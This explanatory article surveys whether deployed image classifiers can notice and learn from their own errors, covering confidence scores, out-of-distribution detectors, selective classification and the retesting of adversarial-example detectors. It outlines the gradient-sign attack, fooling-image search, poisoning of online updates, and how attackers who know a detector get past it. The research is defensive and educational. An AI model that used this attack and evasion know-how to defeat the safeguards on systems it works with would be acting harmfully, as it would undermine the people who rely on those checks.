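# Whether trained neural networks can detect their own mistakes and learn from them after deployment

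## What a network needs in order to learn from a failure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer sets the weights by working through examples. People then use the trained network on new inputs, such as photographs, scans or emails, and the weights normally stay fixed. A network with fixed weights that labels a photograph of dough "jigsaw puzzle" today will give the same photograph the same label next year, even if many people have noticed the mistake.

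Researchers in machine learning, computer security and AI safety have tried to build systems that can detect their own errors in use and learn from them. This would be useful because networks fail on inputs unlike their training examples, and attackers can build inputs that make them fail. Much of the research uses image classifiers, where a person can usually see whether the answer is right.

### How a classifier gets its answer and its weights

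A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Take a small one with three classes: cat, dog and fox. The network converts the numbers that make up a photograph into one raw score per class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Murray and Onken (2020), in *Softmax regression*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, give the two steps. The exponential function makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one:

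$$f_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score of class $k$ and $f_k$ is its probability. Raw scores of 2.0, 0.7 and 0 for cat, dog and fox give probabilities of 71%, 19% and 10%. The classifier's answer is "cat", and its confidence, the largest class probability, is 71%. The probabilities must add up to one and there is no class for "none of these", so even for a photograph of an elephant, the formula divides all the probability among cat, dog and fox.

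Training needs labelled examples. A label is a row of numbers with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. In the simplest classifier, where each class score is a weighted sum of the input's features, one training step changes the weights of class $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,(y_k - f_k)\,x$$

where $y_k$ is the label's entry for that class, $x$ the input and $\eta$ a small step size. Suppose the photograph shows a dog. The differences between label and prediction are then −0.71 for cat, +0.81 for dog and −0.10 for fox, so the step lowers the cat score for this photograph and raises the dog score. In a deep network $x$ stands for the output of the earlier layers, and an extension of the same calculation adjusts those layers as well. Swersky, in a note for a University of Toronto course, points out that the correction shrinks to zero once the predicted probabilities equal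 the target.

That formula requires the label $y$. After deployment, the system has $x$ and can compute $f$, but nobody supplies $y$. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a cat door. Developers train a detector on pictures of cats and dogs, ship it inside a door that admits only cats, and never update it again. If the door shuts out the owner's cat, the network receives no signal that it made an error. Even if it did, the shipped program has no step that would change the weights, since computing a prediction only reads them.

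### Three kinds of failure

Developers usually test a classifier on examples held back from the same collection as the training data. This test assumes that all examples come independently from the same source, as Goodfellow (2018) describes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Some failures occur even when this assumption holds. Others occur because it no longer holds, either because conditions have changed or because someone has deliberately violated it.

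Labelling a picture of dough "jigsaw puzzle" is an ordinary mistake on familiar data. The picture comes from ImageNet, a public collection with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large image model of the time had made on one set of ImageNet test pictures. One was the dough, whose pieces were shaped roughly like puzzle pieces. A panel of five reviewers concluded that 298 of the 676 were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was right or defensible, or the official label was wrong. The panel rated about 41% of the other 378 as major, meaning that a person who knows the classes would find them obvious.

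A photograph of verdigris, the green crust that forms on copper, is unfamiliar to the same kind of model, and every answer the classifier can give is wrong because verdigris is not among the 1,000 classes. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 2,000 pictures from classes outside the list, keeping those that a standard network had assigned to a listed class with high confidence. Because they selected for errors, the collection is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but the pictures also misled networks that were not used to select them. Such a picture is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. A distribution shift is a change between the training data and the data a model meets in use, and it can occur without any new class. Hendrycks and colleagues found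 that networks trained on alligators classified pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

Attackers can produce errors to order. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph of a panda, which a network had labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence, and changed its pixels slightly. The network labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Their method turns the mathematics of training around. Training computes how each weight should move to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the prediction fits the label. The attack computes how each pixel should move to increase it:

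$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

$J$ is the loss, and $\epsilon$ caps the change to any one pixel. If the changes all push the score in the same direction, their total effect grows with the number of pixels, so even tiny changes to a photograph can have a large effect. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

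An adversarial example is a normal input altered, usually slightly, so that the model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, who coined the term, later preferred a wider definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. His example is an unaltered phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Under the narrower definition, the photo is just an unfamiliar input, and nothing in its pixels would show that the photographer was trying to make the model fail.

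Fooling images are images that people cannot recognise as anything but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. They are made from scratch rather than by altering a normal picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates an image at random and keeps the version to which the network gives the highest probability. For a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced unrecognisable images with at least 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet network was harder to fool with static-like images. After 20,000 rounds, the search had found images above 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, although images built from regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% across the classes after 5,000 rounds. Goodfellow and colleagues then showed that random noise could fool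 a digit network without any search. Of 10,000 noise samples, 98% received a probability above one half for some digit.

The danger of an attack depends largely on who moves first. Goodfellow observed that when the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, but when the defender moves first, the attacker can study the defence and design an attack to get around it. This is called an adaptive attack, and he regarded the difficulty of withstanding such attacks as the main reason the problem remained unsolved. A deployed network with fixed weights has always moved first, because it cannot change in response to an attack. An attacker who finds one input that works can also send it repeatedly, a weakness that later led Goodfellow to propose models that change during use.

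### Two missing facts

Correcting a network's weights after a failure requires knowing both that the answer was wrong and what the right answer was. When there are only two classes, ruling out one identifies the other, but when there are a thousand, learning that the panda is not a gibbon still leaves 999 candidates. In the case of the verdigris, none of the available classes is correct.

A confident wrong output supplies neither fact. In the panda experiment, the network was much more confident in the wrong answer than it had been in the right one, so a rule that accepted only answers above 90% would have rejected "panda" and accepted "gibbon". By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues found that radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only near points resembling their training examples, were considerably less confident on the inputs that fooled them. But these networks generalised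 poorly, and the deeper versions had high error even on their training data.

If a system uses its own predicted probabilities in the training formula in place of the missing label, every difference $y_k - f_k$ is zero and the network doesn't change. If it treats its top answer as certain, the difference for "gibbon" is +0.007, which pushes the network very slightly in the wrong direction. The true label would have given −0.993, a correction about 140 times as large and of the opposite sign. So the more confident a network is in a wrong answer, the less it can learn from the error without help. Many unlabelled inputs together may still carry information about how conditions have changed. Test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it is asked to classify, relies on that information.

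During development, the right answer can be easy to get. Someone who alters a panda photograph to attack their own network knows that it still shows a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues describe training on such images as learning from a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. A deployed system receives the altered picture without the original, so it has no label to copy.

A network also needs some assumption about how new conditions relate to the old ones, because without one it cannot learn a reliable classifier for the new conditions. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a world in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats", while the pictures stay the same. A system that receives only the pictures cannot tell that anything has changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks from AI, cautions that a difference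 in distribution does not by itself establish a failure, since much depends on which features changed and how robust the system is. A detector, meaning a rule or model that flags an input as unfamiliar, attacked or likely to be misclassified, may therefore be right to flag an input as unfamiliar even when the classifier's answer is correct.

### From noticing to checking

Learning from a failure in use takes five steps. One of the ImageNet errors that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed, in which the model labelled a chinchilla "hamster", can illustrate them.

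1. Notice. Something has to single out the picture, whether a detector, a disagreement with another source of information or a complaint from a user.
2. Obtain the answer. A person, an instrument or a later event has to supply "chinchilla". This can take real work: to confirm one prediction of "taxi", the reviewers identified a city from a bridge in the background and then looked up what its taxis look like.
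3. Update. The weights have to change so that the network handles this chinchilla and others like it. ImageNet has no chinchilla class, so here somebody must also add an output. The change must not cost the network its earlier skills, a loss known as catastrophic forgetting.
4. Guard. If inputs from outside can alter the weights, an attacker can send inputs chosen to make the updates harmful, which is called poisoning.
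5. Check. Someone has to establish that the new weights do better than the old ones, on hamsters as well as chinchillas, and this again takes labels or a substitute for them.

Systems differ widely in who carries out the steps and when. In online learning, the model updates as inputs arrive. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this cycle with a forecast of tomorrow's stock price. The model makes a prediction, the true price becomes known the next day, and the model adjusts before predicting again. Here the correct answer arrives without anyone having to supply a label, which seldom happens when a model classifies photographs.

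The more conventional approach is periodic retraining. Engineers collect failures over weeks or months, have people label them, train a new version and release it if it passes their tests. When conditions drift slowly, they can start from the existing weights and train briefly on recent data. Periodic retraining gives them time to discard suspicious examples and compare the versions before anyone depends on the new one, but the old weakness remains until the release. It also relies on the organisation, rather than the network, to notice the failure and find the answer. Online updating corrects failures sooner but leaves much less time to screen the data and test the changes.

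### How the question entered AI safety research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists robustness to distributional change as one of five research problems concerning accidents with AI systems. Its running example is a cleaning robot that learned its job on factory floors and then, in an office, tries to wash the pets with soap. The paper also raises the concern that a medical classifier could give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no one passes the case to a doctor. In the paper's formal setup, a model trains on one distribution, $p_0$, and is then used on another, $p^*$, with plenty of labels for $p_0$ and few or none for $p^*$. The goals are that the model should often perform well on $p^*$ and that the system should recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can ask a person or act conservatively.

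Most of their discussion was about predicting well under new conditions and estimating how often a model errs there. They said less about what should follow a warning. They noted that asking a person may be impossible when time is short, and that it may be unclear what to ask when the outputs are complicated. They also mentioned using a good estimate of the model's performance to adapt the model.

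In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues addressed change during use more explicitly. They argued that developers cannot anticipate everything during training, so models will need to adapt to a changing world and improve from novel experiences, and they asked for work on protecting such models from poisoned data. They also observed that existing defences against attackers were typically static, and suggested that future ones could evolve during use to counter adaptive adversaries. These were research proposals without experiments to back them. Detection, the first step of the loop, was also far from solved. They reported that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise as anomalous.

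## Flagging likely mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector flags every answer for which the classifier's confidence, a number it already computes, falls below a threshold. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used images, text and speech to test whether low confidence separates a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from inputs like the training data. Researchers still compare new detectors with their results.

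### Low confidence as a warning

Accuracy is a poor way to score a detector. If a classifier is right 98% of the time, a detector that never raises an alarm is also right 98% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of errors that a detector catches against the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

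Suppose a classifier gives three right answers with confidences of 95%, 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones with confidences of 80% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 83%. An uninformative confidence score has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and on two collections of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. Confidence separated right from wrong answers well on all three, though less well where the classifier made more errors:

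| Training data | Classifier's error rate | AUROC for detecting errors | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

The same score also picked out many OOD inputs. Its AUROC was 95% when the CIFAR-10 network received photographs of whole scenes, such as landscapes and rooms, and 85% when the digit network received letters in printed typefaces. Unfamiliar text was sometimes harder to detect. For a network trained to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles, the AUROC was 80% on tweets but only 61% on weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper prose.

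The last column of the table shows that confidence is misleading as a probability. The digit network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%, and random noise got 91%. Confidence still worked as a detector because most real digits scored even higher than the noise. Softmax tends to produce high numbers because the exponential function grows fast. With two classes, a lead of 3 in the raw score gives 95% confidence and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%, whatever the input.

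A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration helps people interpret an individual confidence score, but it doesn't make the score good at detecting mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that calibration is independent of ranking, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that is right on 80% of its inputs and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the errors.

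Ranking inputs by confidence also fails on fooling images. In the supplement to their study, Nguyen and colleagues report their ImageNet network's confidence on all 50,000 validation pictures. The median was 86.7% for pictures the network classified correctly and 33.7% for those it misclassified, so a threshold could help separate the two groups. But the median for the fooling images was 88.1%. A threshold of 86.7% would therefore reject half of the network's correct answers and still accept at least half of the fooling images. Averaging the outputs of three different networks didn't solve the problem. A search against all three together still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Because these images came from a search for high confidence, they can't be used to estimate how often confidence fails on ordinary inputs.

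### Choosing a threshold

AUROC summarises every threshold at once, but a working system needs to pick one. A strict threshold leaves few errors among the accepted answers and rejects many good ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe this trade-off with two quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

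$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{E[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Here $g(x)$ is 1 if the system accepts its answer and 0 if it abstains, while $\ell(x)$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve is flat if the score is unrelated to whether answers are right. If the score ranks answers well, the curve drops steeply as coverage shrinks, because the first answers the system withholds are mostly wrong.

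The curve suggests an obvious way to reach a target error rate: collect labelled examples that the network did not train on, and find the lowest threshold at which the accepted ones contain few enough errors. The trouble is that the result may owe something to luck. A threshold that leaves 1% errors in the sample might leave 2% in use. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this by computing the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the sample. If $m$ accepted examples contain $k$ errors, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

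$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate is $b$, and $\delta$ is the tolerated risk that the bound is wrong. For instance, if 1,000 accepted examples contain no errors and $\delta$ is 0.001, the bound is about 0.7%.

Their algorithm sorts the examples by confidence and tries the middle example's confidence as the threshold. It lowers the threshold if the bound is below the target error rate and raises it if the bound is above. Each try halves the remaining range, so 5,000 examples need only 13 tries. Each try also adds another chance of a misleading result by chance, so the algorithm divides $\delta$ by the number of tries.

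On CIFAR-10, a network with about 94% accuracy could answer 79% of the test pictures under a 1% error target, with a measured error of 0.9% on those pictures. The share answered was lower on ImageNet, where ResNet-50, a standard network, answered 65% of the pictures at a 10% target, 49% at 5% and 26% at 2%. The measured error stayed within the bound in every reported test. *Learn then Test* (2021) applies the same kind of binomial bound within a more general method for controlling errors, and also tests it on ImageNet.

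These guarantees depend on the inputs in use coming from the same source as the labelled examples. Jaeger and colleagues chose thresholds for a 15% error target on CIFAR-100, then applied them to pictures with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other corruption. The error exceeded the target by a negligible amount on clean pictures, but the guarantees began to fail as the corruption grew. So the method is dependable for ordinary mistakes on familiar data, but a distribution shift can invalidate the threshold without the calculation showing it.

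Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 inputs and gets 200 of them wrong. A detector that catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct answers will raise 160 true alarms and 980 false ones. Only 14% of the alarms point to a mistake, so a person reviewing them must check about seven for each error found. The detector also misses 40 errors, which remain among the 8,860 unflagged answers.

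Whether this is good enough depends on how the system responds to an alarm. If it abstains, the error rate among the answers it gives falls from 2% to 0.45%, and it still answers 89% of inputs. If it instead treats every alarm as proof of a mistake and updates its weights, it will train against 980 correct answers.

The balance depends on how common errors are. If the classifier had made 2,000 errors, the same detector would have raised 1,600 true alarms and 800 false ones. AUROC does not show this difference, because it compares one right answer with one wrong answer regardless of how many there are of each. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on precision, the share of alarms that are real. For errors on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 97% and this area was 48%, still far above the 1.7% expected from random alarms.

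### Distance and density

Confidence depends on how strongly an input's features favour one class over the others. An input can strongly favour one class and still be unlike anything in the training data, so many researchers have tried to measure unfamiliarity directly.

A widely used method comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, presented at a conference in 2018. It works on the network's features, the numbers that come out of the layer just before the class scores. After training, a program runs the training pictures through the network, computes the average features of each class, and measures how the features vary around these averages. For a new input, it finds the distance to the nearest class average:

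$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

$h(x)$ stands for the features of the input, $\mu_c$ for the average features of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within the classes and how the features vary together. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance. A low value of $M(x)$ means the input is far from every class.

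Unlike ordinary distance, this measure divides by the usual variation. Suppose one feature typically varies by 10 units within a class and another by 1 unit, and the two are unrelated. A difference of 5 units from the class average adds only 0.25 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature, but 25 if it is in the second, because training pictures of that class almost never differ that much in the second feature.

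Lee and colleagues tested the score on a CIFAR-10 network with pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Confidence flagged 32% of the house numbers, and the Mahalanobis score flagged 55%. They raised the latter figure to 96% by combining distances from several layers of the network and changing each input slightly to raise its score. This last step separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones more clearly.

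For this result, Lee and colleagues chose the settings for the additions using sample pictures from the same collection that the detector then had to flag. A deployed system rarely has such samples, so they also tuned the settings with adversarial examples made from the training data, and they report that this preserved the performance.

Another approach is to model the inputs themselves. A density model learns from unlabelled pictures to give any picture a number, called its density, which should be high for pictures similar to those it was trained on. A system could then refuse to classify any picture with low density. The idea goes back at least to the 1990s.

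In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) expected a density model to assign lower density to unfamiliar pictures, but found the opposite. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house number therefore had roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical new CIFAR-10 picture.

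The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd pictures could not explain the result. Two other types of density model behaved the same way, as did models trained on clothing and tested on digits, and models trained on faces and tested on house numbers. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher scores to CIFAR-10, so the effect did not run in both directions. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the effect using the mean and variance of the pixel values in the two collections and the shape of the model's density function.

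An input can have a high probability density and still look unlike the data. For example, if a point's 3,072 coordinates are drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the point will nearly always lie about 55 from the centre. Yet the density is highest at the centre, where points almost never land. Any test that rejects only low-density inputs would accept a point there, even though it looks like none of the data. Likewise, a fooling image made of simple regular patterns need not have a low density.

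In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that improving the density model may not improve detection of unfamiliar inputs. They fitted a density to the features of ImageNet pictures, then made the fit worse in steps, and detection improved at every step. They also found that the training loss of a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, could not separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures.

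### Whether later scores beat confidence

Several groups have trained networks to estimate their own reliability. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes a network that learns to classify inputs and to reject some of them at the same time, for a coverage (the share of inputs it accepts) chosen in advance. On image collections, it made fewer errors than the confidence baseline at most coverage rates. On one collection, its largest relative advantage was 14%, at 80% coverage, while at 95% coverage the difference was not statistically significant.

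Such methods are hard to compare because training a network differently also changes which mistakes it makes. A method that made the classifier worse by adding easily spotted errors would raise its AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues instead recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. Lower values are better, and a method can achieve them by preventing errors or by catching them.

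The choice of measure can change which method ranks higher. ConfidNet trains an additional network to predict the probability of the correct class. It had outperformed a method based on dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that ConfidNet had the better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the dropout method made the classifier itself more accurate and left fewer errors undetected overall.

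They then compared confidence with newer scores on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue scans. The tests covered ordinary errors, corrupted pictures, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. None of the methods from the literature beat the softmax baselines, plain confidence and its dropout average, across this range. The comparison did not include *SelectiveNet*, but it did include other trained rejection scores.

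The Mahalanobis score did best when inputs were very different from the training data. For a transformer, a newer type of network, trained on house numbers and given CIFAR-10 pictures, the average error among accepted answers was 4.9% with the Mahalanobis score and 5.3% with confidence. Confidence did better when the inputs were new varieties of familiar classes, such as new breeds of dog. On one such collection, the error was 10.5% with confidence and 15.9% with the Mahalanobis score, so the better choice depends on which inputs a developer expects.

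Confidence appeared weaker than it is partly because of rounding. Computers commonly store numbers with 32 bits, which can round a very high probability to exactly 1, so answers that should rank differently end up tied. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of test pictures and reduced the AUROC from 95% to 86%. Computing the probabilities with 64 bits reversed the drop, so some published methods that outperformed confidence may have been compared with a version weakened by rounding.

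In more recent work, Li and colleagues describe the confidence baseline as still highly competitive, even on newer tests that separate new classes from mere changes in appearance. But when they tested 14 ImageNet networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, confidence and similar scores also accepted more than 60% of the OOD pictures on average.

### Why unfamiliar and wrong are different

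Much of this research scores detectors on whether they recognise OOD inputs, although their practical purpose is usually to catch wrong answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, examined what would happen if OOD detection worked perfectly. Because they knew which dataset each picture came from, they could simulate a detector that flagged every OOD input and nothing else, then count the classifier's errors that it missed.

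They did this for 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar data, with two networks each. In more than half of the 18 tests with new classes, where every answer to an OOD input is necessarily wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors. The missed errors were ordinary mistakes on familiar pictures. The detector missed a larger share of errors in tests with brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures and with adversarial examples.

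It also rejected many good answers. At one level of added brightness, a CIFAR-10 network lost about 13 percentage points of accuracy but still classified more than 80% of the pictures correctly. A detector that flagged all of these pictures as unfamiliar would have been right about their origin, but most of the answers it flagged would have been correct. There is also no clear point at which a gradually brightened picture becomes out-of-distribution, whereas anyone with the correct label can check whether the classifier got it wrong.

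Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and found that those that looked best at recognising OOD inputs were not always best at catching errors. For catching errors, they suggest a small improvement. A detector that learns what is "normal" from all the training data will also learn from the pictures the network misclassifies, 127 out of 50,000 in one example, and treat them as normal. Leaving those pictures out raised the share of errors that a simple detector caught from 75% to 77%, with little effect on false alarms.

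Li and colleagues go further and argue that most detectors are unsuited to recognising unfamiliar inputs. Low confidence means that no known class scores clearly above the others, which can happen with familiar pictures as well as unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, so more than one label is reasonable. Confidence-based scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only around 60%. Conversely, pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, received about the same confidence as ordinary ImageNet pictures.

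Distance in feature space has a related weakness, since a network learns only the features it needs for its task. In one experiment, a small network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and was then given pictures of dogs. It had never needed features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the two overlapped almost completely in feature space. The Mahalanobis score, which is based on this distance, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%, hardly better than guessing.

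One study measured how much of detectors' failure comes from the features by training a separate classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) features. A real detector has no such examples, so the classifier's performance is a rough upper limit on what any feature-based detector could achieve. Even with the largest model tested, trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of new classes. Existing detectors did worse still, partly because they gave weight to features that don't help distinguish familiar inputs from OOD ones. Selecting the relevant features improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average, but the best selection for one set of OOD images made detection worse on others.

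Two common remedies use examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. One is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the additional class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The other remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on a large set of unrelated pictures. It improved detection for most sets of new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of the known classes, which a good classifier should still classify correctly.

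More training data can also make detection worse. Some methods estimate how uncertain the network's weights are, given the limited data, and treat high uncertainty as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This uncertainty disappears with enough data, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that such a detector became worse as the training set grew.

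### What familiar data cannot teach

A better network could not remove all of the difficulty, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Even someone who knows both curves exactly cannot sort every input correctly. The best rule treats larger numbers as more likely to be unfamiliar, and it has an AUROC of 92%.

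A density model that describes the familiar data perfectly does worse than the best rule. It gives −2 and +2 the same density and so scores them as equally unfamiliar, which lowers the AUROC to about 86%. To match the best rule, the model would need a centre far below 0, and it would then no longer describe the familiar data at all.

Suppose the unfamiliar inputs might instead centre on −2. If they do, the rule that was best in the previous case has an AUROC of 8%, far worse than guessing. The training data are identical in both cases, so a learning method that receives only those data will produce the same detector in both. No single detector can reach 92% in both cases, and collecting more familiar data cannot show which case applies.

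The argument extends to images. Any detector that accepts most familiar inputs must accept some range of inputs, and it will miss an unfamiliar source whose inputs all fall within that range. So no method that learns only from familiar data can guarantee good detection for every possible unfamiliar source. A guarantee requires an assumption that limits the possible sources, such as that unfamiliar inputs always keep a certain distance from the training data. This assumption may be reasonable for a camera that sometimes photographs the wrong kind of object, but it is much harder to justify when an attacker can look for inputs that the detector accepts.

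## Detecting fooling inputs when the attack is unknown

Developers rarely know which attack method their network will face, and they have built two families of detectors in response. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes them as supervised detectors, which learn from examples of known attacks, and unsupervised detectors, which learn only from normal inputs and flag anything that departs from them.

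### What each family assumes about the attacker

To build a supervised detector, developers attack their own network and train a second model to tell the attacked pictures from the originals. They don't need a theory of how the two differ, because training finds a difference. But the model learns only from the attacks in its examples, so the method assumes that future attacks will be similar. The full Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues is supervised because it combines the distances from several layers using a model trained on normal and attacked pictures.

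Unsupervised detectors do not need examples of attacks. One, called feature squeezing, simplifies a picture by smoothing it or reducing its number of colour levels, and flags the picture if this changes the network's output a lot. Another stores the features of normal pictures and flags a new picture that has few close neighbours among them. These methods assume that an attack disturbs the property they measure and that the attacker cannot restore it.

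Detectors in both families often rely on a network's internal features, which ties them to that network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, studied how to keep a supervised detector after developers replace the network it protects. The new network's features generally don't match the old ones, so the researchers trained a small module to translate between them. In tests with four attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector, the adapted detector had a higher overall AUROC than one trained from scratch, although training from scratch remained competitive when data was very scarce. A network that learns from its failures could have the same problem, because changing its weights can also change the features its detector depends on.

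### Ten detectors retested

Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), retested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They had to rebuild seven of the ten because the code was not public. They used the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, and considered three kinds of attacker:

- one who does not know that there is a detector
- one who knows the detector completely, including its weights
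- one who knows what type of detector it is and how its developers trained it, but has neither its weights nor its exact training data.

They recorded how often attacks succeeded and how much the attacker had to change each picture, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A detector that forces an attacker to make large, visible changes is useful even if it doesn't stop every attack.

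Many of the original tests used weak attacks. One detector, a second network that examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the pictures that two simple attacks produced. Carlini and Wagner then tested it with a stronger attack of their own. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the attack pictures and also flagged 28% of normal ones, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

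All ten detectors failed against an attacker who knew them. Some of the results were:

| Detector | Data | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knew the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "attack" class in the classifier | MNIST | Caught 98.5% of attacks | All attacks succeeded, with changes 10% larger |
| Second network examining inner layers | CIFAR-10 | Caught 81% of attacks | Attacks succeeded, with changes 34% larger but still invisible |
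| Blurring the picture first | MNIST | Neutralised 80% of attacks | Attacks succeeded, with changes no larger |
| Variation under dropout | MNIST | Caught 75% of attacks | 98% of attacks succeeded, with changes 80% larger and almost visible |

Detectors that used a second network were the least effective. Carlini and Wagner found this unsurprising, since an attacker who can fool one network can fool a classifier and a detector together. Keeping the weights secret also did not help much. They trained two copies of the classifier with the extra "attack" class on separate halves of the data, then attacked one copy without using the other. The attacks also fooled the other copy 98% of the time, and needed changes only 4% larger than the same kind of attack on an undefended network.

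Some unsupervised detectors relied on differences that had little to do with attacks as such. Hendrycks and Gimpel broke pictures down into components and found that attacked pictures had unusual weight on the components that barely vary in normal data. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this for handwritten digits and traced the cause to the border of the picture. The digits sit in the middle, so the pixels around the edge are nearly always zero, and typical attacks changed them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such empty border.

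Another detector flagged pictures whose features lay in regions with few training examples. It worked on pictures of digits when the attacker was unaware of it. But on CIFAR-10, 80% of the attacked pictures got more normal scores than the originals.

Carlini and Wagner considered only one of the ten detection methods "not completely broken". It runs the network repeatedly with dropout and raises an alarm if the outputs vary too much. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew about the detector had to change images about five times as much as without it, but people still could not notice the changes.

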